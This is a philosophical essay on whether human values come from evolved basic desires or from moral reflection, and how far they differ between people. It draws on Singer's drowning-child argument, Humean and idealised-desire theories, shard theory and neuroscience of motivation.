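# Do Human Values Come from Philosophical Reflection or from Basic Desires, and How Far Do They Differ Between People?

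## The question and the terms it needs

People care about food, friends, reputation, fairness, art and the fate of their children. They want some of these things only as a means to something else, and the rest for their own sake. The source of these ultimate concerns is an old question in ethics, metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true) and moral psychology (the study of how people reach moral judgements). One answer is that they come from evolved desires shared by the whole species. Another is that they come from moral reasoning, in which a person draws general principles from her judgements about right and wrong and may give up some of her desires in the process. Which answer is right bears on how much people's values differ and whether a short description could capture them.

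Suppose a woman named Anna wants a comfortable house, the admiration of her colleagues, and safety for her two children. She needed no argument to want these things. Then a friend points out that three of her opinions about rescue don't fit together. She thinks she must ruin an expensive coat if that is what it takes to save a child drowning in front of her. She also thinks she may buy such a coat instead of sending the money to save a child abroad. Yet she can name no difference between the two children that ought to matter. After some weeks, Anna gives up the opinion that she may buy the coat. She now believes that distant strangers count for as much as people nearby, and she starts to give away a tenth of her salary, although she feels little for the people it helps and would still love a new kitchen.

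One could count all four of these as her values. One could also say that she really values comfort, status and her children, and that equal concern is a theory she has picked up or a way of thinking well of herself. Or one could say that equal concern alone is her value, because it is the only one of the four she has examined and accepted on its merits, and that the others are urges she happens to have.

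### Four questions in one

Part of the trouble is that "which are her values?" runs together four questions:

- What causes people to have the values they have?
- Which of their values keep their authority after reflection?
- How far do values differ from one person to another?
- How complex are they?

A reader commenting on *Outline of possible sources of values*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, noted that the "source" of values can mean what caused them, how people discover them, or what kind of fact makes a claim about them true. The last two differ in traditional Kantian ethics, where a person discovers her duties by conscious reasoning, but the facts that make them duties lie outside any human mind, much as mathematical truths are supposed to.

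Anna's case shows that answering one of the four questions leaves the others open. Suppose psychologists could trace both her wish for status and her love for her children to natural selection. She might still decide that the wish for status is petty and that she would be better off without it, while standing by the love without reservation. Similarly, Anna may have listened to the argument for giving only because she wanted to impress her friend. That would be embarrassing, but it would not show that the argument is bad.

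The cause of people's values also doesn't determine how far those values differ. Anna's brother has much the same evolved make-up as she does, started from nearly the same opinions, and heard the same argument. But he resolved the difficulty differently, by deciding that distance matters after all, so the two now disagree even though both of them reasoned.

The diversity of people's values is also independent of their complexity. A whole population might share one set of values that takes a thousand pages to write down. Or each member's values might fit in a single sentence, which for some is "make everyone as happy as possible" and for others "look after yourself". Simple values can also have a complex origin. If Anna reasoned until her only remaining value was equal concern for everyone's welfare, her values would be fairly short to state, whatever mixture of drives she began with. Whether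 anyone would end up there is part of the dispute over complexity of value, the thesis that a few simple rules can't capture what humans care about.

### Desires, drives and final values

A basic desire is a motivation that can arise without reasoning and is found across the human species. Hunger is the clearest example. Others are fear, attachment and the wish for status.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, however, separates two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person desires whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the genuine-attraction sense, she desires what appeals to her and what she views with some enthusiasm. Heathwood illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man who has worked all morning longs for a walk in the country. Then a note arrives from an acquaintance in deep depression who relies on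 his company, and with a sinking heart he goes to visit him. In the behavioural sense, he wanted to make the visit more than he wanted the walk, since he freely chose it, but in the genuine-attraction sense he did not want to make the visit at all. Anna's giving is like the visit, and her kitchen is like the walk.

In the behavioural sense of "desire", a person wants to do whatever she does willingly, so the claim that all values rest on desires would be true by definition and would explain nothing. The claim is worth arguing about only if it means that Anna's motive for giving comes from something like sympathy or the wish for status, which she had before her friend spoke.

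Some basic desires are also consequentialist drives, meaning that they aim to bring about some state of the world. Hunger is one, since a hungry person who finds the fridge empty goes to the shop, and if the shop is shut she tries the neighbours. Reflexes, habits, and rules about how to act, such as "never lie", are not consequentialist drives. A commenter on *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, an essay about inconsistent preferences, imagines having a reflex to slap himself whenever he sees the colour red. The slap serves no aim of his, and he would get rid of the reflex if he could.

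The name does not refer to consequentialism, the moral theory that the rightness of an act depends on its outcome. It also does not imply that a person with many such drives is a planner with a single goal. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on evolved motivation, describes such a planner, a creature that values only reproduction. This creature would never feel hungry, and would eat because it knew that starving creatures leave no offspring. Humans instead have a separate drive to eat, which works just as well in people who want no children.

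A final value is something a person values for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, calls these "intrinsic values". He contrasts money, which people value for what it gets them, with honesty, which at least some people value for itself. He takes final values to be psychological facts that a complete analysis of someone's brain would in theory reveal. This is less obvious for a person, whose beliefs, feelings, habits and principles are mixed together and often conflict, than for a machine with its goal written down in one place.

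People can also be unsure which of their own values are final. Heathwood describes a father who very much wants to see straight A's on his son's report card. The desire may be merely instrumental, but the father might have to think for a while before he could say why he wants the grades.

### Intuitions and what reflection does with them

A philosophical intuition is a judgement about a case or a principle that seems true before anyone has argued for it. *Intuitions about Cases and Principles* (Galan Tames, 2018) gives the judgement that suffering is bad as an example of an intuition about a principle, and the judgement that I must prevent this particular person from suffering as an example of an intuition about a case. Anna's conviction about the drowning child is an intuition about a case, and her sense that mere distance cannot matter morally is an intuition about a principle.

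Moral philosophers usually count only some of these judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes John Rawls's 1971 proposal to keep only "considered judgments", the ones a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Unlike an intuition, as philosophers typically describe it, a considered judgement may be the result of reasoning.

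Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches when she has adjusted her judgements about cases and her general principles until they fit together. *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* gives an example. Bob says that ten years is a fair sentence for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Later, when he has forgotten the question, he says that five years is fair for a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. When he is shown both answers, he could insist that the poor deserve harsher punishment, but he is more likely to decide that he was prejudiced and change his answers so that the greater theft gets the longer sentence.

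Bob has reached what philosophers call a narrow equilibrium, which only makes the opinions someone already has more consistent. A wide equilibrium also takes into account rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology and society, and it can overturn opinions the person began with. Writers also differ about how final an equilibrium is. Many philosophers mean a state that the next good argument may change. Others mean the state a person would settle in permanently after considering every argument there is. Nobody has reached that final state, so claims about it are much harder to check.

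Idealised values are what a person would value after some specified improvement, such as fuller information, more time to think or the removal of errors. If Anna learned that her charity wastes its money, she would want to give to a different one, and that second preference is her idealised one. The best-known formula comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was asking what goals an AI should have. He suggested that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had more of the character they wish they had. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* quotes this formula while arguing for an alternative.

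Much depends on what is "specified" in this definition. Correcting Anna's beliefs about charities doesn't change her final values, and almost nobody objects to it. Giving her a thousand years of philosophical argument might change them, and it is much less clear that the new values would still be hers. So two people can agree that idealised values are the ones with authority and still disagree about nearly everything else.

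### The desire-based view and the reflection-based view

On the desire-based view, final values are basic desires or grow out of them through learning and means-end reasoning. Reasoning can tell Anna how to keep her children safe and can correct her factual mistakes, but it cannot give her a new end. This is broadly David Hume's position, with evolution added to explain why people have the ends they do. If Anna now gives to strangers, the argument must have connected them with something she already wanted, perhaps by rousing her sympathy or by making her ashamed to look unfair. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* comments bluntly that human values have a well-understood source in evolutionary psychology and are not a mysterious philosophical problem.

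On the reflection-based view, a person's idealised values come mainly from moral reasoning, which can create values and reject desires. Under the strongest version of this view, Anna needs a reason to turn her wish for status into a value, even if she has no reason to reject it. The wish is a fact about her, like her height. If she finds on reflection that she has no reason to value status, the wish only influences her behaviour. The view does not require moral realism, the claim that some moral statements are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Anna's reasoning could settle what she values without discovering any such independent truth.

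As stated, the two views can partly answer different questions. Someone might accept the desire-based view about what causes values and the reflection-based view about which of them have authority. The views conflict over whether reasoning can add a final value that no earlier desire supports, or remove one that a desire still supports. In the opening part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Michael Smith sets out three claims that show why this conflict is hard to avoid: moral judgements express beliefs, anyone who makes a moral judgement thereby has some motive to act on it, and motives consist partly of desires. Each claim sounds plausible, but together they look inconsistent, because a belief alone does not seem to guarantee a desire. In Anna's case, the puzzle is how coming to believe that strangers count equally could give her a motive to pay. A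 defender of the desire-based view can answer that she already had the desire, while a defender of the reflection-based view can answer that accepting the argument produced it.

Mixed views are possible, and may well be more common than either pure view. The commenter on *Outline of possible sources of values* holds that values result from applying conscious thought to intuitions, some innate and some cultural, and that no facts make value claims true. *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, a blog essay, describes how a bodily need can lead to a principle. A person who needs nutrients feels hunger. She comes to think of some foods as inherently healthy, and finally insists on organic food even where it has no measurable benefit. The desire explains why she has values about food at all, but not why she values organic food in particular.

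Some changes in values fit neither view neatly. The blog post *Choosing for changing selves I* cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new society. The emigrants need not have heard an argument for the new values, and their basic desires are presumably unchanged.

### Three kinds of difference, and a way to measure agreement

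Value diversity is how far people's final values differ, and they can differ in three ways.

People can value different kinds of things. One man cares about his family honouring its ancestors as an end in itself, while his neighbour cares about this only because the first man does.

People can give different weights to the same kinds of things. For example, two voters may both value personal freedom and public order, but one would give up far more freedom than the other for the same gain in order.

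People can also have the same desire but rival interests. Heathwood describes two friends who each secretly crave the last slice of pizza. They conflict because they share a self-indexed desire, one whose object mentions the person who has it: "that I get the slice". Likewise, Anna and another mother may each want her own children to be safe, yet have to compete for the last two seats in a lifeboat. A species whose members all had the same self-indexed desires could still quarrel all the time. People who value different things, however, may get along easily, as when one wants the house by the sea and the other wants the house in the hills.

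For questions with two answers there is a simple measure of agreement. Suppose that a share p of people answers yes, and pick two people at random. Both say yes with probability p², and both say no with probability (1−p)², so they agree with probability

p² + (1−p)².

With a 95/5 split, the chance that two random people agree is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. With a 60/40 split, it is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so even a clear majority can leave agreement between individuals barely above the minimum of 0.5, which an even split gives. Disagreement also adds up over many questions. If ten questions each split 95/5 and their answers were independent, two random people would agree on all ten only about 37 per cent of the time. With 60/40 splits, they would do so about 0.14 per cent of the time. Real answers tend to be correlated, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

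What the measure detects depends on the question. The two voters agree completely when asked whether freedom matters and whether order matters, and their different weights show only when they have to choose between the two. If 99 per cent of parents say they want their own children to be safe, two parents chosen at random give the same answer with probability 0.98. That figure would be the same whether there were seats for everyone's children or for almost nobody's.

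## How values could be built from basic desires

A defender of the desire-based view has to explain how motives that nearly everyone has, such as hunger, fear and wanting to be liked, could lead people to care about things nobody starts life caring about, like well-cut dovetail joints. In that explanation, moral reasoning can't add an end of its own along the way.

A four-year-old named Tom might give his grandfather a lopsided wooden boat, then make another because the old man beams at him. At ten he wants sharp chisels, because blunt ones tear the wood. At forty he is a cabinetmaker, his grandfather is long dead, and he spends an evening smoothing the back of a drawer that no customer will look at.

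On the desire-based view, Tom inherited a drive that made approval rewarding, and experience linked that drive to woodwork. Planning then led him to want other things, such as chisels, and finally he came to want good work for its own sake. Psychologists know a good deal about how rewards train behaviour, but the last step, on which the view most depends, is much harder to observe.

### Why people have many motives instead of one

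Natural selection spreads genes that leave more copies in later generations, including through relatives who carry them. Biologists call success at this inclusive fitness. Tom wanted his grandfather to smile, but he has never wanted inclusive fitness.

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why humans have many separate motives when evolution selects only for reproductive success. He grants that a creature with the single goal of reproducing is possible in principle. It wouldn't even need a separate drive for curiosity, since it would explore whenever it knew that exploring tends to help it reproduce.

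His explanation depends on the order in which brains acquired their abilities. To pursue fitness as a goal, an animal would need the concept of fitness and a lot of knowledge about what promotes it. People have had the idea of natural selection for less than two centuries, and biologists worked out the role of things like reciprocal altruism even more recently. But brains could learn from rewards long before any animal could think that far ahead. A good reward signal comes soon after the animal acts and is only distantly linked to reproduction. For example, an animal that eats sugary food in autumn stores fat, which helps it survive the winter and mate in spring. The animal doesn't need to know any of this, because apples taste good to it and it only has to work out how to get more of them.

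When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. Rebuilding the system of rewards around one explicit goal would have taken many changes at once, and natural selection works in small steps. So people enjoy sex with contraception, sweets that do them no good, and Bach's music.

Contraception is good evidence that people do not aim at fitness. The proposed order of events has weaker support, because Yudkowsky argues from what selection can and can't easily do and does not compare species or trace the history of particular brain circuits. Even if people inherit many motives, that doesn't establish whether their values would still be complex after reflection.

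Researchers have proposed a more specific history for the drive in Tom's case. According to UC Santa Barbara, a team there and at the University of Montreal argues that pride evolved because our foraging ancestors lived in small bands and often faced disaster. People whom others valued could expect help in bad times, so it helped to weigh others' approval against immediate self-interest. *Pride* (Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm, 2023) links the same emotion to gaining social rank. The two accounts differ on how approval benefited our ancestors, but under either one, a child can enjoy approval without thinking about disaster or rank.

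### How experience attaches a drive to an object

The simplest model of learning from reward fits in one line. Let V be the value that a brain currently assigns to an activity, r the reward that actually follows, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. After each attempt,

new V = V + α(r − V).

If Tom starts with V = 0 for woodwork, each smile is worth 1, and α is 0.2, then V is 0.2 after one smile and 0.36 after two. After ten it is about 0.89, and he feels drawn to the workbench before anyone smiles.

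In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, a general account of human values based on this kind of learning. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular circumstances. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. The result is a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to spend time with the friend again when the friend is nearby. *Shard theory*, a later post, retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to look for it, and then to keep track of where it might be, so a taste for sugar develops into something like planning.

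Shard theory fits the desire-based view in that it does not require moral reasoning. But an argument that accompanies it counts against a popular version of that view, on which evolution gave people ready-made desires for such things as status or their families' welfare. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes could not specify such desires directly. Genes can help to wire a detector for cute faces to the nerve cells of the eye, because those cells are in a predictable place, and the detector can trigger a reward. But a person learns her concepts of death, family and higher status, and where and how her brain stores them depends on her experience, so there is no fixed location where genes could attach a fear or a reward.

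One reply is that everyone might learn the concept of a person in roughly the same part of the brain. Turner answers that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people store the concept would miss it in those blind people, so he concludes that such a circuit can't be what makes people care about one another. His estimates of the chance that genes reach several such thoughts are guesses not based on measurement. He started at about 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after a conversation, and then lowered it to 3.

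Several readers thought Turner was too confident, and one cited imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing that moves and stays nearby, which is normally its parent. Once it has learned what the parent looks like, it follows only the parent. The inherited cue is crude, so a chick that meets a human or a glider first may follow that instead. The reader suggested that similarly rough cues could steer people towards attraction, jealousy and empathy. Turner accepts the chick example, where the animal can see the cue, but he can't think of a cue that would reliably indicate being cheated.

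Another reader argued that genes could work through the body. Animals regulated hunger and responded to danger long before they had a cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of the learning. As the cortex develops, it learns to predict these older bodily states, so thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off a bodily fear reaction. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the mechanism also works for abstract ideas.

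One could also object that the same argument would wrongly imply that genes can't produce a spine, since they contain no picture of a finished one. The cases are not quite alike, because a spine develops in the same place in everybody. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, takes the middle position that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate and inclines people to learn certain kinds of pattern in certain places, but that they still have to learn the patterns.

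If Turner is right, Tom inherited a liking for smiles and warm voices, not a wish for approval as an adult would understand it. He learned from those smiles and voices that it matters what other people think. This does not damage the desire-based view, because a wish that almost every child acquires without reasoning, from almost any upbringing, still counts as a basic desire even if it is not complete at birth. It does change what the view predicts, though, since children who grow up in very unusual circumstances might lack some "basic" desires altogether.

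### Motives and valuations in the brain

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp gave the best-known list of inherited motivational systems. In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998) he described seven, which he labelled seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic (the distress of separation) and play. He studied them mainly by stimulating small areas deep in the brains of animals. Depending on the site, stimulation produced an organised attack, flight or eager exploration. The animals would also work to switch some of these states on and others off, which suggests that the states matter to them and are more than sequences of movements. Young rats without a cortex still wrestled with each other, so play does not depend on the cortex.

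Critics such as Lisa Feldman Barrett doubt that circuits for attack or flight are circuits for anger or fear as people experience them. But the desire-based view requires only that distinct motives arise without reasoning, and the animal experiments are fairly strong evidence that they do. The experiments are much weaker evidence that a love of justice or of fine joinery comes from the same seven sources.

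Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has tried to fill part of this gap. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his theory that the brain consists of two interacting systems. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no content and learns from experience. A mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. In the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes takes up Turner's difficulty for the social drives, asking how inherited circuits can respond to a person's understanding of other people if that understanding is entirely learned.

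His proposal includes a circuit that produces four kinds of social reward, which he names in *Social drives 1*. They come from sympathy, approval, an enemy's suffering and provoking an enemy. *Social drives 2* shows how the reward from approval could attach to almost anything. If Carol admires Doris, and Doris likes honesty, loyalty or baggy jeans, Carol can adopt the same thing so that Doris associates her with it, and the thought of that association feels good to Carol. Tom admired his grandfather, who admired clean joints. If his grandfather had cared only about speed, the same drive might have made Tom a fast, careless carpenter.

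Important parts of Byrnes's theory are speculative. He models the difference between friends and enemies on hunger. One group of nerve cells in the hypothalamus is active when an animal is hungry, a neighbouring group is active when it is full, and each group inhibits the other. He says that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the corresponding cells for friend and enemy.

The brain seems to work out what things are worth in more than one way, which would be a further complication even if we had a complete list of drives. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) reviews research on two of these ways. Model-free valuation favors repeating actions that were rewarded before, as in the formula above, and underlies habits. Model-based valuation uses a picture of the world to predict where an action will lead.

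Experiments with rats show the difference between acting for an outcome and acting from habit. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food repulsive by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training pressed less, even when the lever no longer delivered food, so they were acting on what they expected it to bring. Adams found that after very long training, rats kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food.

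Tom can act from habit or in pursuit of a goal. Out of habit, he reaches for the place where the sandpaper was kept in his old workshop, then he curses and walks to the new cupboard to get it. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that people's choices may look inconsistent because several systems compete, and that the model-based system might contain a more consistent set of values, which people would endorse if they understood their own brains. They also report a complication, which is that the brain usually encodes value relative to a shifting reference point, such as whether a person thinks she owns something.

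Later work makes the division between the systems less clear. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that when they explained a standard laboratory task to volunteers more carefully, nearly all the choices looked model-based. Some of the apparent habits in earlier studies may have come from people misunderstanding the task.

### What reasoning can add

At ten, Tom wanted sharp chisels because he had worked out that blunt ones tear the wood. David Hume thought that all practical reasoning works this way, by finding how to get what we already care about. *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) divides reasoning into two kinds, one about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and the other about causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the sum by itself would not move him to pay. Similarly, the fact about chisels matters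 to Tom only because he minds torn wood.

Hume's second argument is that beliefs represent the world and can therefore be true or false, while passions do not represent anything. An angry man is in a certain state, just as he might be thirsty or more than five feet tall. Reason discovers truth and falsehood, so it cannot show that a passion is mistaken. This is why Hume calls reason the "slave of the passions". He allows that a passion can loosely be called unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, like the fear of a ghost, or when it leads someone to choose a means that won't work. In both cases the mistake is in the belief, and the passion ends once the person sees it.

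Hume argues that when people feel reason fighting their desires, as they often do, they are feeling a calm passion, which they mistake for reason because it causes so little commotion. On this view, a calm passion stops Tom when he wants to leave the drawer rough late at night. Heathwood connects calm passions with desire in the behavioural sense and violent passions with genuine attraction.

Whenever someone acts on a principle without visible emotion, a Humean can say that a calm passion was at work. This may be correct, but it makes Hume's theory difficult to test. To make the claim testable, the Humean would need independent evidence of the passion, for instance that the person had it before hearing the argument for the principle.

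Bernard Williams applied a similar thought to reasons for action. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he claims that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach the motive to do it by sound deliberation from the motives she already has. Sound deliberation, for Williams, includes correcting false beliefs. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic has a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, because he would not want to if he knew what it was.

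Williams illustrates the claim with Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave. Owen's family insist that he join the army, as all his male ancestors did. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing else he cares about would lead him to enlist. The family may call him ungrateful or a disgrace, but according to Williams, they can't truthfully say that he has a reason to enlist. If they keep saying so, Williams thinks they are either trying to bully him or making a misleading claim that it would be better if he enlisted.

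How much this supports the desire-based view depends on what Williams counts as a person's existing motives. He includes loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional response and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. He also allows deliberation to involve imagination, which can create new desires. So a person might reach a commitment to strangers that couldn't have been predicted from their basic desires. Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that someone who thinks reason alone can move people to act may accept Williams's requirement, by holding that every rational person already has what it takes to be moved by a moral principle. Williams's claim rules out reasons that could never move the person who is supposed to have them, but it doesn't show that every motive goes back to evolution.

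### When a means becomes an end

Tom would stop wanting sharp chisels if he gave up woodwork, but he still wants to do good work after the death of the grandfather whose approval first made it attractive. John Stuart Mill described this kind of change in *Utilitarianism* (1861), observing that people first want money for what it buys, and that some come to want it more than anything it could buy. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called such changes the functional autonomy of motives and gave skilled work as one example. He wrote that a good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job even when neither praise nor his living depends on it, and even when his standards cost him money.

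Allport described the change better than he explained it. The simple learning formula predicts instead that Tom would have given up woodwork soon after the funeral. If V for woodwork is 0.89 when the smiles stop, it drops by a fifth with every attempt and is below 0.1 after ten attempts.

Another reward may have replaced the approval. Children seem to enjoy getting better at things, and by the time his grandfather died, Tom may have been getting this pleasure from the work itself. The approval would then have led him to an activity that satisfied a second basic desire.

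Another possibility is that the approval continues in Tom's imagination. A commenter on Turner's essay notes that, on Byrnes's theory, the hardwired system can reward a person for a plan he only imagines. Tom may picture his grandfather pulling out the drawer and running a thumb along the back.

The two explanations imply different things about what Tom values. If he enjoys mastery, he might be just as happy with a different craft. If he is still working for his grandfather's smile, good work is not a final value for him. In principle, one could tell the cases apart by asking what would make him stop, such as learning that his grandfather had secretly despised fussy finishing. But Tom has probably never had to find out what would, and his own report may be wrong.

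A third possibility is that Tom asked himself whether a flaw nobody can see is still a flaw, and decided that it is. Reasoning would then play a larger part than Hume allowed, unless the question mattered to Tom only because he already cared about flaws.

### Correcting beliefs and keeping the motives

A person's desires can rest on mistakes, so few defenders of the desire-based view give full authority to whatever someone wants. One remedy is to ask what the person would want if she knew the facts. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton each developed an influential version of this idea.

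In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, while nobody praises her, blames her or tells her what is worth wanting. Brandt expects several kinds of desire to fade: those that depend on false beliefs, those artificially instilled by a culture, those generalised from an untypical experience (such as a child's lasting dislike of dogs after a single bite), and those exaggerated by early deprivation. If Tom had grown up with cold parents and now craved praise so badly that one lukewarm customer could ruin his week, his craving would be in the last group.

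Brandt's procedure can therefore remove a desire for something a person wants for its own sake, but it does so without moral reasoning. By dwelling on what praise actually brings him, Tom weakens an old association, much as a habit fades when it goes unrewarded. He never concludes that craving praise is unworthy. Desires that do not come from such mistaken associations remain unchanged.

Railton's version, in "Moral Realism" (1986), uses an imagined adviser. A traveller named Lonnie feels wretched and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His adviser is Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge of his body, mind and circumstances. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to be in Lonnie's place, rather than what he wants for himself, since he may not need a drink. The answer is clear fluids, and facts about Lonnie's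 own constitution make that advice right. Railton also insists, in a passage Heathwood quotes, that what is good for a person must be connected with something he would find compelling or attractive.

Lonnie's case is easy because he wants to feel better and is only wrong about how. David Sobel raised a harder case in 1994. To compare whole lives, the ideal adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But someone who has lived as a celebrity cannot also know what it is like to be a villager who has never heard of celebrity, and living either life would change what she cares about. The added information would then change the adviser's motives as well as correct her beliefs, so it is doubtful that she would still speak for the original person.

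Heathwood gives up idealisation altogether, although he describes a case that seems to favour it. A smoker spends a miserable month quitting because he fears cancer decades later, then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. With full information, he might never have wanted to quit. Heathwood thinks he can explain why the month was bad for the smoker without correcting the man's desires for missing information. The month was bad because cigarettes attracted him throughout, while quitting was only something he made himself do.

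### Motives that may not be values

Some motives, like the smoker's, move people to act but don't seem to be values. This is a problem for the desire-based view, and better information won't solve it.

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man gets no pleasure from it and doesn't want to hear anything. Quinn could not see how this disposition gives him any reason to turn on radios. Derek Parfit imagined injecting someone with an addictive drug, who then wakes each morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, which he always has at hand. The dose is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Each dose satisfies one of his strongest desires, but it is hard to believe that the drug has made his life better.

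Heathwood would discount both motives, because neither the radio nor the injection appeals to the person, so these are desires only in the behavioural sense. Tom's love of good work would count, provided the finished drawer really pleases him. But Heathwood is asking what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, and the answer may not carry over to values. Anna, for example, gives money to strangers without enthusiasm. If only attraction counted, her wish for a new kitchen would reflect her values, but her giving would not. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also rejects preference as an adequate definition of values. He proposes that values are mental representations that encode how rewarding the brain expects things to be. This definition would include more than conscious enthusiasm, but it would again leave it unclear why some values should have authority over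 others.

Harry Frankfurt answers, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), that people also have desires about their desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug, he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict who has the same craving but does not care which of his desires he acts on. The two may behave identically. The craving feels attractive to both, so Heathwood's distinction would not separate them either. Muehlhauser and Helm give everyday examples, such as Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't.

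Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If the addict's craving needs something to give it authority, his wish to be rid of it seems to need the same. A defender of the desire-based view can say that the wish reflects more of him, since it comes from his love for his children, his fear of dying and his shame, while the craving comes from a chemical and a habit. Watson thought the wish has authority because it expresses the addict's judgement about what is worth doing.

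## How values could be built by philosophical reflection

If the addict's judgement that staying clean is worthwhile comes only from fear and shame, a defender of the desire-based view can accept everything Watson said. But on the reflection-based view, people can also reason their way to such judgements, and may end up with aims they did not have in any form when they started.

People who build their values by reflection need something to reason from. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, holds that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so there is little choice but to appeal to human judgement. Most moral philosophers do this in roughly the same way. They collect judgements about cases, propose a principle that fits most of them, explain away or drop the ones that don't fit, and then apply the principle to new cases. Someone may also start with a principle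 and work down to cases, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people have considered judgements about broad principles too.

### From a shallow pond to distant strangers

Anna's dilemma about the coat comes from Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, written in 1971, when millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He says he ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a death.

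Suppose Anna agrees, and also judges that she would have to wade in even if the child were a foreigner, and even if several other adults were standing on the bank doing nothing. She still thinks she may buy the coat.

Singer then proposes that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A weaker version of this principle requires us to act only when we would give up nothing morally significant. Both versions fit Anna's judgements about the pond but conflict with her opinion about the coat. Neither depends on distance, so under both a stranger in Bengal has the same claim on her as a neighbour's child ten yards away.

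She could look for a different principle that lets her keep that opinion. Perhaps she only has to help people who are near her. To test this, she imagines watching on a security monitor as a child drowns in a pond two hundred miles away. She could drain the pond by pressing a button, but that would cost her the price of a coat. She thinks she would have to press it, so nearness can't be what matters. Or perhaps she must deal with emergencies she happens to come across, but needn't go looking for them. This principle fits all of her judgements, including the one about the coat. She still has to decide whether it identifies a morally important difference or only describes when she usually feels obliged.

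At this point philosophers often try to explain away the awkward judgement. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), Peter Unger argued that people respond to how conspicuous a need is, and lose heart when they think of the vast number who will still need help whatever they give. Neither seems a good reason to let a particular child die. In 2003, Joshua Greene added that our ancestors had no way to save strangers on the other side of the world, so we did not evolve an urge to save them. If these explanations fully account for what Anna thinks about the coat, she can apparently give up that opinion without losing anything worth keeping.

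Natural selection presumably also explains why the sight of a child drowning in the pond distresses us. If an evolutionary origin discredits Anna's indifference to the distant child, it should also discredit her concern for the near one. Singer could reply that the child's death is plainly bad, whatever made us notice it. I find it hard to deny that the death is bad, but then its badness supports the principle, and the evolutionary explanation adds little support.

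Anna could also make her opinions consistent by deciding that she doesn't have to save the child in the pond. Almost nobody does this, because people hold the judgement about the pond much more strongly than the one about the coat. To be consistent, she has to change one of her opinions, and which one she changes depends on how strongly she holds each.

Once Anna accepts the principle, she can apply it to cases that no basic desire was shaped for. Singer concludes from the stronger version that people should keep giving until another gift would harm them about as much as it would help the recipient, which is far more than Anna's tenth. The same reasoning extends to people who are not yet born. Lukas Gloor, who worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group on reducing suffering, extends it in the group's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* to worlds so distant that we could never receive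 any information from them, since suffering there is still bad for whoever undergoes it.

Some philosophers think that such demanding conclusions count against the principle. The procedure allows this, because a principle also has to fit the judgement that people can't be morally required to do so much. When Anna settles on a tenth, she may be giving that judgement some weight, or she may just be failing to live up to what she believes.

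### Why exceptions look like mistakes

Hedonism is the view that we should maximise pleasure and minimise pain, utilitarianism that we should give everyone's welfare equal weight, and egoism that we should pursue our own interests. Each fits many common intuitions but conflicts with others. It is a little odd, then, that each has sincere adherents, since the theory contradicts some of what they already believe.

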